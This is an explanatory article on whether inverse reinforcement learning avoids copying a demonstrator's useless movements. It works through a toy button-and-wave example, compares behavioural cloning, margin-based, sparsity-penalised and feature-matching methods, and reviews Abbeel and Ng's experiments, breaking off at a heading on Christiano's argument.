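# Does inverse reinforcement learning avoid copying an expert's useless movements?

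## The claim that learning a reward avoids copying

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of an expert at work to infer a reward function (a rule that scores what happens) under which the expert's behaviour makes sense. They then train a machine to earn as much of that reward as it can. Engineers use IRL when they can show a task more easily than they can define what doing it well means. Driving is the usual example. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver trades off, including following distance, speed and a slight preference for the middle lane. They concede that they drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

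IRL can leave out some of an expert's pointless movements, but not all of them. Textbooks and lecture notes often make a broader claim. They argue that a machine that copies actions will copy the pointless ones too, while a machine that has learned the goal can leave them out.

### States, rewards and policies

Most work on IRL describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define an MDP by five parts. The states are the situations an agent can be in (for a car, its position, its speed and the traffic around it), and the actions are what the agent can do there. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each action taken in a state. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that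 sets how much later rewards count.

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each available action. The value of a policy is the expected total of its discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives immediately, 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that a low γ favours immediate rewards, and that any γ below 1 keeps the total finite even if the process never ends. Discounting also means that an action that only uses up a step makes every later reward count for less.

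A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and searches for an optimal policy, typically by trial and error.

### Copying the actions

A demonstration is a record of the states that an expert, called the demonstrator, passed through and the actions the expert took in them. The most direct way to train another agent, the learner, on these records is behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning that uses no reward function. Training adjusts a model until its output for each recorded state is close to the recorded action. *Learning from imitation*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, describes the aim as replicating the behaviour as closely as possible, "regardless of what the demonstrator's goals might be".

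The best-known weakness of cloning is that small errors carry the learner into states the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. Stanford's lecture notes *Imitation Learning* illustrate this with a driver crossing a city. A cloned policy learns that the expert turns right at a certain junction, but has no example to follow at a junction the expert never visited. This problem has little to do with copying useless movements. The DAgger algorithm addresses it by letting the learner drive, asking the expert what to do in each state the learner reached, and adding the answers to the training data. The learner still copies the expert's useless movements, because the new answers come from the same expert with the same habits.

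Behavioural cloning treats an expert's wasted motions as correct actions to reproduce, just like the useful ones. Gammelli and colleagues say that demonstrations often contain much information irrelevant to the task, and they count identifying what is worth imitating among the field's central challenges. Behavioural cloning by itself has no step for making that selection.

### Inferring the reward

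*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Broadly, the procedure has three steps.

1. The researcher collects demonstrations and specifies the MDP without its reward: the states, the actions and usually the transition function.
2. The method searches for a reward function that best explains the demonstrations. It normally restricts the search to a convenient form, such as a weighted sum of features (measured properties of a state or action, like speed or distance to the kerb) or a neural network. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so each method also needs some rule for choosing among them.
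3. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the chosen reward.

Many methods alternate between inferring a reward and training a policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm estimates a reward, trains a policy on it, compares the result with the expert's behaviour and then revises the estimate. Either way, the true reward expresses the purpose of the task, and the recovered reward is what the method outputs. In the plain three-step version, the learner trains on the recovered reward and not on the demonstrations, so it can pick up a demonstrator's quirks only if the recovered reward favours them or fails to rule them out.

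How much of the behaviour a reward should explain depends on why someone wants the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two motives from Ng and Russell, which are modelling how humans and animals learn and building agents that succeed in some domain. A biologist who fits a reward to a foraging bee wants it to explain the bee's detours, while an engineer building a delivery robot would prefer one that doesn't make such detours. Both use the same mathematics, and none of the three steps takes their purpose into account.

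### Who claims it, and on what grounds

A programming textbook from Packt makes the strongest claim, that IRL works out the expert's goal "instead of copying the demonstrations", which frees the agent from the teacher's actions. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) contrast asking how an expert solves a task with asking why the expert behaves that way, and add that a learner trained on the recovered reward may match or even surpass the expert. The Stanford notes also say that an agent that learns the expert's intent can potentially outperform the expert. *Learning from imitation* makes a weaker claim, that IRL does not necessarily imply mimicry, since the trained agent may find more efficient ways to maximise the discovered reward. But the same section later says that a system meant to surpass its expert needs an explicit model of human error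 to decide which parts of the behaviour to discard.

These statements draw on an older remark by Abbeel and Ng, who call the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". (Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), credits the same words to Ng and Russell.) Arora and Doshi reason that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a policy unusable, while the reward function still describes what the agent is trying to achieve.

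The remark supports the claim less than it seems to. Abbeel and Ng present it as a presupposition of reinforcement learning and report no test of it. It also concerns the reward that defines the task, so a recovered reward has the same virtue only to the extent that it agrees with the true one. Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function. They guarantee that the learner performs about as well as the expert, as measured by that unknown function. This guarantee is useful, but a learner can meet it while keeping all of the expert's quirks.

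Some of the support for the claim actually supports a different one. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes a hypothetical learner that imitates a very talented Go player. A cloned policy may land in a losing position unlike anything in its training data, whereas an IRL learner can use trial and error to find out how to win from there. This is a good argument that IRL helps a learner cope with unfamiliar positions, but it doesn't show whether the learner would also drop a habit of the player's that never helped win a game.

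Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expects less of IRL. He describes most IRL research as a technique for imitation, and says the early algorithms aimed to match the demonstration, not exceed it. The hope is that IRL supplies a good inductive bias for imitation (a built-in tendency to extend the data in some ways rather than others), so that the learner needs fewer demonstrations and generalises somewhat better. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) similarly describes IRL as seeking rewards that explain demonstrated behaviour and can guide a learner towards similar behaviour, whereas scores of task progress can be used to judge an attempt without requiring it to resemble the demonstrator's.

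Even on the modest view, IRL and cloning can produce different behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator uses technique X half the time and technique Y the other half, and the learner can reproduce X but not Y. A cloned policy spends half its time doing Y badly. An IRL learner can discover that X earns a decent reward and use only X. But it drops Y because Y is too hard for it, and Y may have been the better technique, so departing from the demonstrator is not necessarily an improvement.

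### What makes a movement useless

A useless movement here means a demonstrated action that contributes to nothing valued by the demonstrator or the person who wants the task done. Such movements differ in ways that affect how IRL handles them.

Some useless movements, such as drumming on the steering wheel at a red light, don't delay the driver. In an MDP, a movement like this leaves the discounted total reward unchanged, so even an optimal demonstrator might make it. Other useless movements, such as circling the block before parking, waste time and fuel. These lower the total, so a demonstrator who makes them is not optimal under the true reward. Ng and Russell's form of IRL assumes that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. When that assumption is false, the recovered reward will probably be distorted to account for the wasteful movements.

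How often the movement occurs also matters. If a driver once hits the wipers when reaching for the indicator, that is a rare, random slip, and more data will dilute it. But a driver who flicks the wipers before every turn has a systematic habit, which will recur just as often in further demonstrations.

Whether a movement is useless also depends on whose goals count. For example, a taxi driver may take a longer road along the river because he likes the view. The detour is bad for the passenger, who pays by the minute, but a reward function that describes the driver accurately will include the river. IRL could learn that reward perfectly, and the learner would then take the detour too. People who say that IRL captures "the expert's goal" often have the passenger's goal in mind, but the two goals match only when the expert cares about nothing except the task.

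### A demonstrator who waves

A very small MDP can distinguish these cases. At each time step, a demonstrator can either press a button or wave. Pressing the button completes the task, ends the episode and earns a reward of 1. Waving earns no reward and uses up one time step. The state records whether the demonstrator has waved yet, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | True reward | What follows | Demonstrator's choice |
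|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet waved | Wave | 0 | Waved | Yes |
| Not yet waved | Press | 1 | Episode ends | No |
| Waved | Wave | 0 | Waved | No |
| Waved | Press | 1 | Episode ends | Yes |

The demonstrator waves once, then presses. Waving again was possible, and the demonstrator did not do it.

The learner receives two state-action pairs but not the column of true rewards. Behavioural cloning reproduces both pairs, so a cloned learner waves once and then presses. It can do this only because the state records the wave. Without that record, the data would show two different actions in the same state, and a cloned policy would in effect choose between them with equal probability at each step, sometimes pressing at once and sometimes waving three times in a row.

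Under the true reward, waving is worse than not waving because it delays the reward by one step, which makes it count as 0.9. The wave is a habit if every demonstration contains it and a slip if one in fifty does. We can't tell from the two pairs whether the demonstrator enjoys waving.

Whether IRL "avoids" the wave depends on both whether the recovered reward favours waving, or having waved, and whether the trained learner waves. The two answers can differ. The recovered reward might include a bonus for waving that is too small to make up for the delay, and a learner that maximises it will press at once. That bonus may still affect what the learner does at another button, where waving causes less delay. Or the recovered reward might contain nothing in favour of waving but leave waving and pressing exactly tied, in which case the learner may wave anyway.

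The usual measures for IRL also blur the distinction between learning a reward and copying, because they can score a learner that copies a useless movement above one that does the job better without it. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing the recovered reward directly with the true one, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They turn instead to measures of behaviour, including the share of demonstrated state-action pairs that the learned policy reproduces and the inverse learning error, which is the distance between the values of the expert's and learner's policies under the true reward. Both measures make sense only if the expert is worth matching. A learner that copies the wave reproduces both recorded pairs and has an inverse learning error of zero. A learner that presses at once reproduces only one of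 the two pairs, and its error from the starting state is 0.1, the gap between its own value of 1 and the demonstrator's 0.9.

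## Which rewards fit a demonstrator who makes a useless movement

The first IRL algorithms assumed that the demonstrator is exactly optimal. They therefore recover a reward that makes the whole demonstrated policy optimal, including any useless movement. Under that reward, a learner in the setting where the demonstrations took place can't earn more by dropping any part of the policy. At best, it earns as much without the useless movement as with it.

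### When a reward makes a policy optimal

Ng and Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, their condition is:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a other than the demonstrator's.

R is a column of numbers, one reward for each state. Pₐ is the table of transition probabilities for action a, and its entry in row i, column j is the chance of moving from state i to state j. The actions are numbered so that the demonstrator chooses action 1 in every state, so P₁ is the table for the demonstrator's action. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and γ is the discount factor. The inequality must hold in every state.

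Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the condition under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. Let R list the reward of each state and V the value of following that policy from each state. P₁V is then the expected value of the next state if the learner does what the demonstrator did, and PₐV is the expected value if it does a instead. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V gives (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where the inverse exists because γ is below 1. The policy is optimal when P₁V is at least as large as PₐV in every state. The current state's reward drops out of this comparison because the learner collects it whichever action it takes, as Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

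Waving and pressing are actions, so the button example needs rewards that also depend on the action. The condition then compares actions by their immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) states the condition as a requirement that no action have a positive advantage. An action's advantage is what an agent gains by taking it once and then returning to the demonstrator's policy.

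### The feasible reward set

Researchers call the set of all rewards that pass this test the feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as all the objectives the expert may be optimising. Earlier definitions were stricter about states the expert never visits, but the demonstrator in the button example visits both states, so the difference doesn't matter there.

The set always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is then optimal, including the demonstrator's. Rewards like this, which fit the behaviour without explaining it, are called degenerate. Zhu and colleagues point out that a reward giving every state the same number is equally trivial. That is true in a task that never ends, but in the button example, pressing ends the episode. A constant reward of 1 per action would make waving forever worth 10, while the demonstrator collects only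 1.9, so that reward doesn't fit the demonstrator.

Ng and Russell considered ruling out the zero reward by requiring the demonstrated policy to be the only optimal one. As Skanda Vaidyanath explains in a review of their paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this removes the zero reward but leaves rewards arbitrarily close to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) fixes the scale instead, considering only rewards that are never negative and add up to 1, which excludes zero. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) adds a policy-dependent term to the learner's objective. If that term favours randomness, for instance, a constant reward makes a uniformly random policy best, so such a reward no longer explains a demonstrator who acts with purpose.

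None of these remedies reduces the set to one reward. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a recipe that generates every member of the set. They state it for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but with a discount factor it becomes:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state) − (a penalty, if the demonstrator does not take a).

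V can take any values, and the penalties can take any values that aren't negative. Reward shaping concerns the choice of V. For useless movements, the choice of penalties matters more, because the reward can penalize every action the demonstrator avoided, including the sensible ones.

Some researchers put off choosing a single reward. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies how accurately an algorithm can estimate the whole feasible set of rewards. An engineer who wants a working learner still has to choose one.

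### A movement that costs nothing

Suppose the demonstrator waves with the free hand while pressing the button. The wave takes no extra time, and the true reward for pressing is 1 with or without it. The demonstrator is then optimal, and the feasibility condition requires only that pressing while waving be rewarded at least as much as pressing alone. The true reward meets that condition with equality, so it belongs to the feasible set. The set also includes a reward function that gives 1.5 for pressing with a wave and 1 for pressing without one, but it excludes any that penalizes the wave.

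Even if the method returns the true reward, pressing with the wave and pressing without it earn the same reward, so the learner's choice depends on how its software breaks ties. A program that takes the first action on its list may wave every time or never, depending on the order of the list, and one that breaks ties at random will wave about half the time. The engineer can prevent the wave by adding a small penalty for movement, but that penalty isn't learned from the demonstrations.

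Requiring the demonstrated policy to be uniquely optimal makes the problem worse, because it excludes the true reward and keeps only rewards that favor the wave. Lindner and colleagues show that the policy is uniquely optimal when every action the demonstrator avoids is strictly worse. But under the true reward, pressing without the wave is just as good as pressing with it.

Ties also seem to occur in ordinary experiments. Zhu and colleagues tested their version of Ng and Russell's method on a 16-by-16 grid, where an agent could move in four directions or stay put, and each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. They gave the method the optimal policy for a known reward. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same pattern of rewards up to scale), and the policy trained on it chose the original action in 94% of states. The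 method's constraints make the original action one of the best in every state, so the mismatches in the other 6%, about 15 states, were probably due to ties or rounding. The experiment is fair evidence that the method works when the demonstrator is optimal, as the method assumes, but it doesn't test a wasteful movement.

### A wave that costs one step

In the original button example, the wave takes a time step, and four numbers describe any reward for the task. Let w₀ and p₀ be the rewards for waving and pressing before the demonstrator has waved, and let w₁ and p₁ be the rewards for each after a wave. The true reward sets p₀ and p₁ to 1 and w₀ and w₁ to 0.

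The demonstrator waves and then presses, which is worth w₀ + 0.9p₁. For this to be optimal, two inequalities must hold:

- w₀ + 0.9p₁ ≥ p₀, so that waving first is at least as good as pressing at once.
- p₁ ≥ w₁ + 0.9p₁, so that pressing after the wave is at least as good as waving again and then pressing.

If pressing earns 1 in both states, the first inequality requires the first wave to earn at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The true reward gives it 0, so it is not in the feasible set. In the recipe from Lindner and colleagues, the true reward would need a penalty of −0.1 for pressing without a wave, and penalties can't be negative. More demonstrations of the same habit would only lead the method to reject the true reward with higher confidence.

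The useless movement looks optimal only if its own reward makes up for the reward lost by waiting one step. With γ = 0.99 that loss would be 0.01, so a tiny reward for the movement is enough to make a patient demonstrator's habit look optimal.

The second inequality limits the reward for a further wave, so w₁ can be at most 0.1 when the reward for pressing is 1. A reward function can satisfy both inequalities comfortably if it rewards the first wave differently from later ones, for example with 0.5 for the first and 0 for the rest.

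If the reward can't depend on whether a wave has already happened, waving always earns the same amount, w, and pressing always earns 1. The first inequality then requires w to be at least 0.1 and the second requires it to be at most 0.1, so w must be exactly 0.1. If w were 0.11, a learner trained on that reward would never press the button, because waving forever would be worth 0.11 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1.1, compared with 1 for pressing at once and 1.01 for waving once and then pressing.

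At exactly 0.1, pressing at once, waving once and then pressing, and waving forever are all worth 1. Every policy ties, as under the zero reward. With this restricted kind of reward, no feasible reward makes one action better than another for the learner.

Relaxing the assumption does not require a detailed model of the demonstrator's mistakes. *Reward Compatibility* also defines a feasible set for an expert whose shortfall under the true reward lies between two known limits. The waving demonstrator's shortfall is 0.1, so with limits of 0 and 0.1 the set would again include the true reward. It would also keep every reward that makes the wave worthwhile, and the method would still have to choose among the rewards in the set.

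### Choosing the reward with the largest margin

Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, describes the requirement that the demonstrator's policy be optimal as a set of linear constraints that could go into a linear programme with no objective, and calls the result under-constrained. Ng and Russell added an objective that favours the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. In each state, they subtract the value of the next best action from the value of the demonstrator's action, and they maximise the sum of these margins over all states. They also cap the size of every reward, since otherwise the method could enlarge the margins indefinitely by multiplying the rewards.

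Their own programme uses rewards on states, but the criterion carries over to actions. Before the demonstrator has waved, the margin is w₀ + 0.9p₁ − p₀. After the wave it is p₁ − w₁ − 0.9p₁. The discounted terms cancel in the sum, which leaves:

summed margin = w₀ + p₁ − p₀ − w₁.

The margin criterion adds the rewards for the demonstrator's two actions and subtracts the rewards for the two avoided actions. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the largest total is 4, reached when the first wave and the press after it each earn 1, and pressing without waving and waving a second time each earn −1. Feasibility required a reward of only 0.1 for the first wave when pressing earns 1. Under the margin criterion, the first wave earns as much as the press that follows, and the learner is penalised for pressing without waving, which is the efficient way to do the job.

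Even if the true reward met the optimality condition, it would score 0 on this sum, the same as the all-zero reward. The criterion selects for rewards that make the demonstrated actions stand out most, whether or not those actions matter.

More recent methods keep the idea and change the details. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, presents a version in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of states and actions. Each demonstrated action should beat each alternative by at least 1, with a penalty for any shortfall. Such methods usually prefer small weights, measured by the sum of their squares. If the four rewards are separate weights and no shortfall is allowed, the smallest solution assigns about 0.33 to the first wave, 0.39 to pressing after it, −0.33 to pressing without a wave, and −0.96 to a second wave, so the reward still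 favors waving before pressing.

If there are instead only two weights, one for pressing and one for waving, the two margins are equal and opposite, because any weight that favours the first wave favours a second just as much. The margins therefore can't both reach 1. Every choice of small weights produces the same total shortfall, so the preference for small weights sets both weights to zero.

Ng and Russell's algorithm for large state spaces also allows violations of optimality, and Vaidyanath reports that it counts negative margins double. With the same two weights, an adaptation of that rule gives the true reward a score of −0.1. A reward that gives 1 for pressing and 0.1 for waving scores 0, the best possible score. The rule therefore allows the true reward but ranks it below one that rewards the wave.

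*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) compares the expert with one bad policy instead of with the best alternative in each state. It uses sampled records of the bad policy and maximises the gap between the rewards the two policies earn. In its experiments, a small number of these records was enough to recover a non-degenerate reward.

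In the button example, the rewards selected depend on which bad policy the researcher picks. A policy that waves or presses at random often presses without waving, so rewarding the first wave and penalizing an immediate press both widen the gap. Within the same limits of −1 and 1, this gives the same four rewards as the margin criterion. If the bad policy waves forever, both policies make the first wave, so its reward cancels out of the gap and the solver can return any feasible value for it.

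Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list several families of rules for selecting a feasible reward, including margins, feature matching, entropy and Bayesian methods. They note that none of these rules guarantees finding the true reward.

### Charging for the size of the reward

A preference for simple rewards seems like a natural way to remove the wave. Ng and Russell penalize the L1 norm of the rewards, which is the sum of their absolute values. They multiply this sum by a weight, λ, and subtract the result from the summed margin. According to The Gradient, the penalty encourages a reward that is non-zero in only a few states.

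In the button example, the penalty can't single out the wave. Moving any of the four rewards one unit in its favoured direction adds 1 to the summed margin and λ to the penalty, for a net gain of 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, all four stay at their limits. If λ is above 1, all four drop to zero together. Zhu and colleagues show that such a threshold always exists, and they suggest setting λ just below it to find the simplest useful reward. Here the threshold is 1, and a λ of 0.99 selects the same reward as a λ of 0.

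At exactly 1, many rewards tie. One of them gives 1 for pressing after a wave and 0 for anything else. This reward is sparse, with only one non-zero entry, but the learner must still wave before pressing because pressing immediately earns nothing.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This removes the effect of the penalty, because every candidate then has the same L1 norm. Any division of the 1 between the first wave and the press that follows satisfies the margin criterion equally well, including one that assigns all of it to the wave.

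The penalty has more effect if the engineer already knows that pressing earns 1 in both states and leaves only the rewards for waving to be inferred. When λ is above 1, the method sets the reward for the first wave to 0.1 and the reward for a second to 0. A larger λ cannot reduce the first reward further, because 0.1 is the lowest value at which the demonstrator is still optimal. With these rewards, the learner is indifferent between waving first and pressing at once.

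| Reward | First wave | Press after a wave | Press without a wave | Second wave | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (not feasible) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Presses at once |
| All-zero reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Pressing fixed at 1, λ above 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Presses at once or waves once first |
| Largest summed margin, λ below 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Waves once, then presses |
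| Margins of at least 1, smallest squares | 0.33 | 0.39 | −0.33 | −0.96 | Waves once, then presses |

Sparsity helps when the useless movement doesn't interfere with the goal and explains fewer of the demonstrator's choices than the goal does. For example, suppose a demonstrator makes eleven independent choices. In ten of them, the demonstrator can press a button or leave it alone, and presses. In the eleventh, the demonstrator can tap a foot or stand still, and taps. The reward has one weight for pressing and one for tapping, so the summed margin is ten times the pressing weight plus the tapping weight. Any λ between 1 and 10 keeps the pressing weight at its limit and sets the tapping weight to zero. The learner then presses in all ten cases, and whether it taps depends on how it breaks the tie between tapping and standing still.

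This works because the weight for pressing adds to the margin in many choices but is penalized only once. If the demonstrator had tapped in ten choices like the eleventh, the two weights would have equal support and would reach zero at the same λ. The result depends on the number of states in which the movement sets the demonstrator apart, since the sum counts each state once however often the demonstrator visits it. A habit that appears in every part of a task can therefore look as important as the goal.

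### Rewards that depend only on the state

The original programme attaches rewards to states. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a simplification they could easily drop, but it matters for useless movements. If a movement doesn't affect the state and takes no extra time, it has the same transition probabilities as the sensible alternative. The two rows of the transition tables then cancel, and the movement contributes nothing to the condition or to the margin. With a state-only reward, the learner is therefore always indifferent to such a movement.

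The state records the wave that delays finishing. Suppose the task has three states: not yet waved, waved and finished. Waving leads to the waved state from either of the first two, and pressing leads to the finished state from either. The demonstrator waves first, which implies that being in the waved state is worth at least as much as being finished, and then presses, which implies the reverse. The two values must therefore be equal. If finishing is worth 1, the reward for each step in the waved state must be exactly 0.1, the same as when the reward for waving couldn't depend on earlier waves.

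Both margins are then zero for every feasible reward, so with any positive λ the programme returns a reward of zero everywhere. Splitting the waved state into "waved once" and "waved more than once" would remove the tie. A state-only reward could then give a positive value to having waved once, and the margin criterion could again select a reward that favours the habit.

Zhu and colleagues encountered similar failures with a demonstrator who pursues several goals in turn. They warn that a method that tries to explain all of this behaviour with one reward is likely to return a reward of zero. They instead cut the record into segments and infer a separate reward for each. They tested this on a 48-by-48 grid where an agent chased a single reward that moved to another square whenever the agent reached it. The record contained 2,022 actions, during which the reward moved 48 times. Given the times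 when the reward moved, the method identified the rewarded squares correctly, and its predicted actions matched the agent's 94% of the time.

For that agent, each segment had a real goal. If someone split the waving demonstrator's record at the wave, the same approach would probably treat having waved as a goal with its own reward.

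## Methods that match the expert's statistics

Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and they train a learner to match the expert's totals on a list of measured features. Their method therefore doesn't need a reward that makes a wasteful movement worthwhile. But the learner still has to reproduce the movement's effects if leaving it out would change one of the totals.

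### How feature matching works

In their setup, the true reward is a weighted sum of features. If φ(s) lists the feature values in state s, each between 0 and 1, and w lists the weights, the reward is w · φ(s), which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Features can describe actions as well as states. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals it collects on average:

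μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The value of the policy is then w · μ(π). Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator must get the same reward, even if nobody knows the weights w. The algorithm searches for such a learner in five steps.

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations, μE, by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded demonstrations.
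2. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t. The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1.
4. Stop if t is no larger than a chosen tolerance, ε.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 3.

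The IRL step finds the weights. It resembles Ng and Russell's margin criterion, but compares the expert with whole policies the learner has already tried, not with every alternative action in every state.

The algorithm returns a list of policies. An engineer can test them and pick a good one, or have a program mix them so that their average feature expectations come as close as possible to the expert's. A learner using the mixture draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end.

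Now suppose that a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, and let w* stand for the true weights, scaled so that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Then:

|w* · μ(π) − w* · μE| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w* is at most 1. The bound holds for every possible w*, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't require the algorithm to recover the true reward.

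Under this bound, a learner that matches the demonstrator to within ε can do at most ε worse or ε better. If the demonstrator loses value through a useless movement, a learner that closely matches the demonstrator must lose nearly as much.

### Matching the waving demonstrator

Suppose the only feature in the button example counts presses. The demonstrator waves before pressing, so the discounted total is 0.9. A learner that presses immediately finishes the task sooner, but its total is 1, so exact matching excludes it.

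The algorithm can still find that learner. If it starts from a policy that waves forever, which has a total of 0, a weight of 1 on pressing gives the largest margin, and this is the true reward. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that presses at once, which has a total of 1. The demonstrator's total of 0.9 lies between those of the two policies, so no weight puts the demonstrator ahead of both, and the algorithm stops.

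An engineer who tests the two policies would pick the one that presses at once, without waving. The automatic mixture would press at once in 90% of episodes and wave forever in the other 10%, which matches the demonstrator's value of 0.9 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0). The IRL step found the right reward, but the mixing step brought back a loss as large as the demonstrator's, and most engineers would like this form of it even less.

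The starting policy also matters. A policy that presses or waves with equal probability at every step has a total of about 0.909, slightly more than the demonstrator's. If the algorithm started from this random policy with a tolerance of 0.01, it would stop immediately and return it. With a smaller tolerance, it would first infer a weight of −1 on pressing, as if the demonstrator were trying to avoid the button.

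Adding a feature that counts waves changes nothing here. Every step before the press is a wave, so the discounted presses plus 0.1 times the discounted waves equal 1 for any policy. A policy that matches the expert's discounted presses therefore also matches the expert's discounted waves.

Including the wave count among the matched statistics starts to matter if the learner can also stand still. Without the wave count, a learner that stands still for one step and then presses matches the demonstrator exactly, copying the delay but not the wave. Matching the wave count also requires the discounted waves to total 1, which leaves no time for standing still.

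If the demonstrator instead waves with the free hand while pressing, the press total is 1 with or without the wave. The learner can therefore wave or not, unless a feature counts waves, in which case it must wave as often as the demonstrator does. If a feature counts a slip that occurs in one episode out of fifty, its total averages 0.02 per episode, and exact matching reproduces the slip at that rate.

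A feature list that leaves out waves may also leave out something that matters, and the method has no way to distinguish the two because it uses only the listed features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error in that approximation.

### What the original experiments measured

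Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of attempts ended in a random move. Each block had a 10% chance of containing a reward. One version of the learner used a feature for each block. Another used features only for the blocks with rewards, but wasn't given their sizes.

With all 64 features, the learner needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than simpler methods that copied actions. It needed fewer still when it had only the relevant features. Their theory points the same way. They prove that it is enough to have

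m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, a 5% chance of failure and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible total, this comes to about 10 million demonstrations for 64 features and 660,000 for six. These figures are far above what the learner actually needed, but they show how irrelevant features add to the statistics that the demonstrations must pin down.

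The expert in the grid experiment followed an optimal policy, so it made no useless movements for the learner to copy. The experiment supports the claim that a compact reward helps a learner generalise from little data, but it doesn't test whether the learner would copy useless movements.

The driving experiment is more informative, because the demonstrator had aims that most people would reject. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and the driver could only choose a lane or leave the road. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy by inspection. The demonstrator's and learner's figures in the table are apparently shares of driving time, since the lane figures add up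 to 1.

| Style | Feature | Demonstrator | Learner | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice (avoid collisions, prefer the right lane) | Collision | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nice | Right lane | 0.5983 | 0.6041 | 0.0318 |
| Nasty (hit as many cars as possible) | Collision | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Nasty | Middle lane | 0.4667 | 0.3196 | 0.0487 |
| Middle lane (ignore all other cars) | Collision | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |
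| Middle lane | Middle lane | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.8126 |

The middle-lane driver's collisions were only a by-product of staying in the lane, but the learner collided almost as often. The recovered reward treated this by-product as desirable, giving collisions a small positive weight. That weight probably made little difference, since a car that never leaves the middle lane will hit the slower cars in it anyway, and Abbeel and Ng make no guarantee about the weights.

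The nasty learner spent about 14% more time in collisions than its demonstrator, so it did better at the demonstrated aim of hitting cars. It also spent much less time in the middle lane. Because the researchers chose one policy instead of a mixture, the learner could depart from the demonstrator's averages in a way that helped it hit more cars.

None of the fifteen features counts lane changes, although Abbeel and Ng list "not changing lanes too often" among the things drivers care about. If a nervous demonstrator had kept switching lanes, the learner would have had to match the time spent in each lane but not the number of switches.

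### Christiano's argument about quirks

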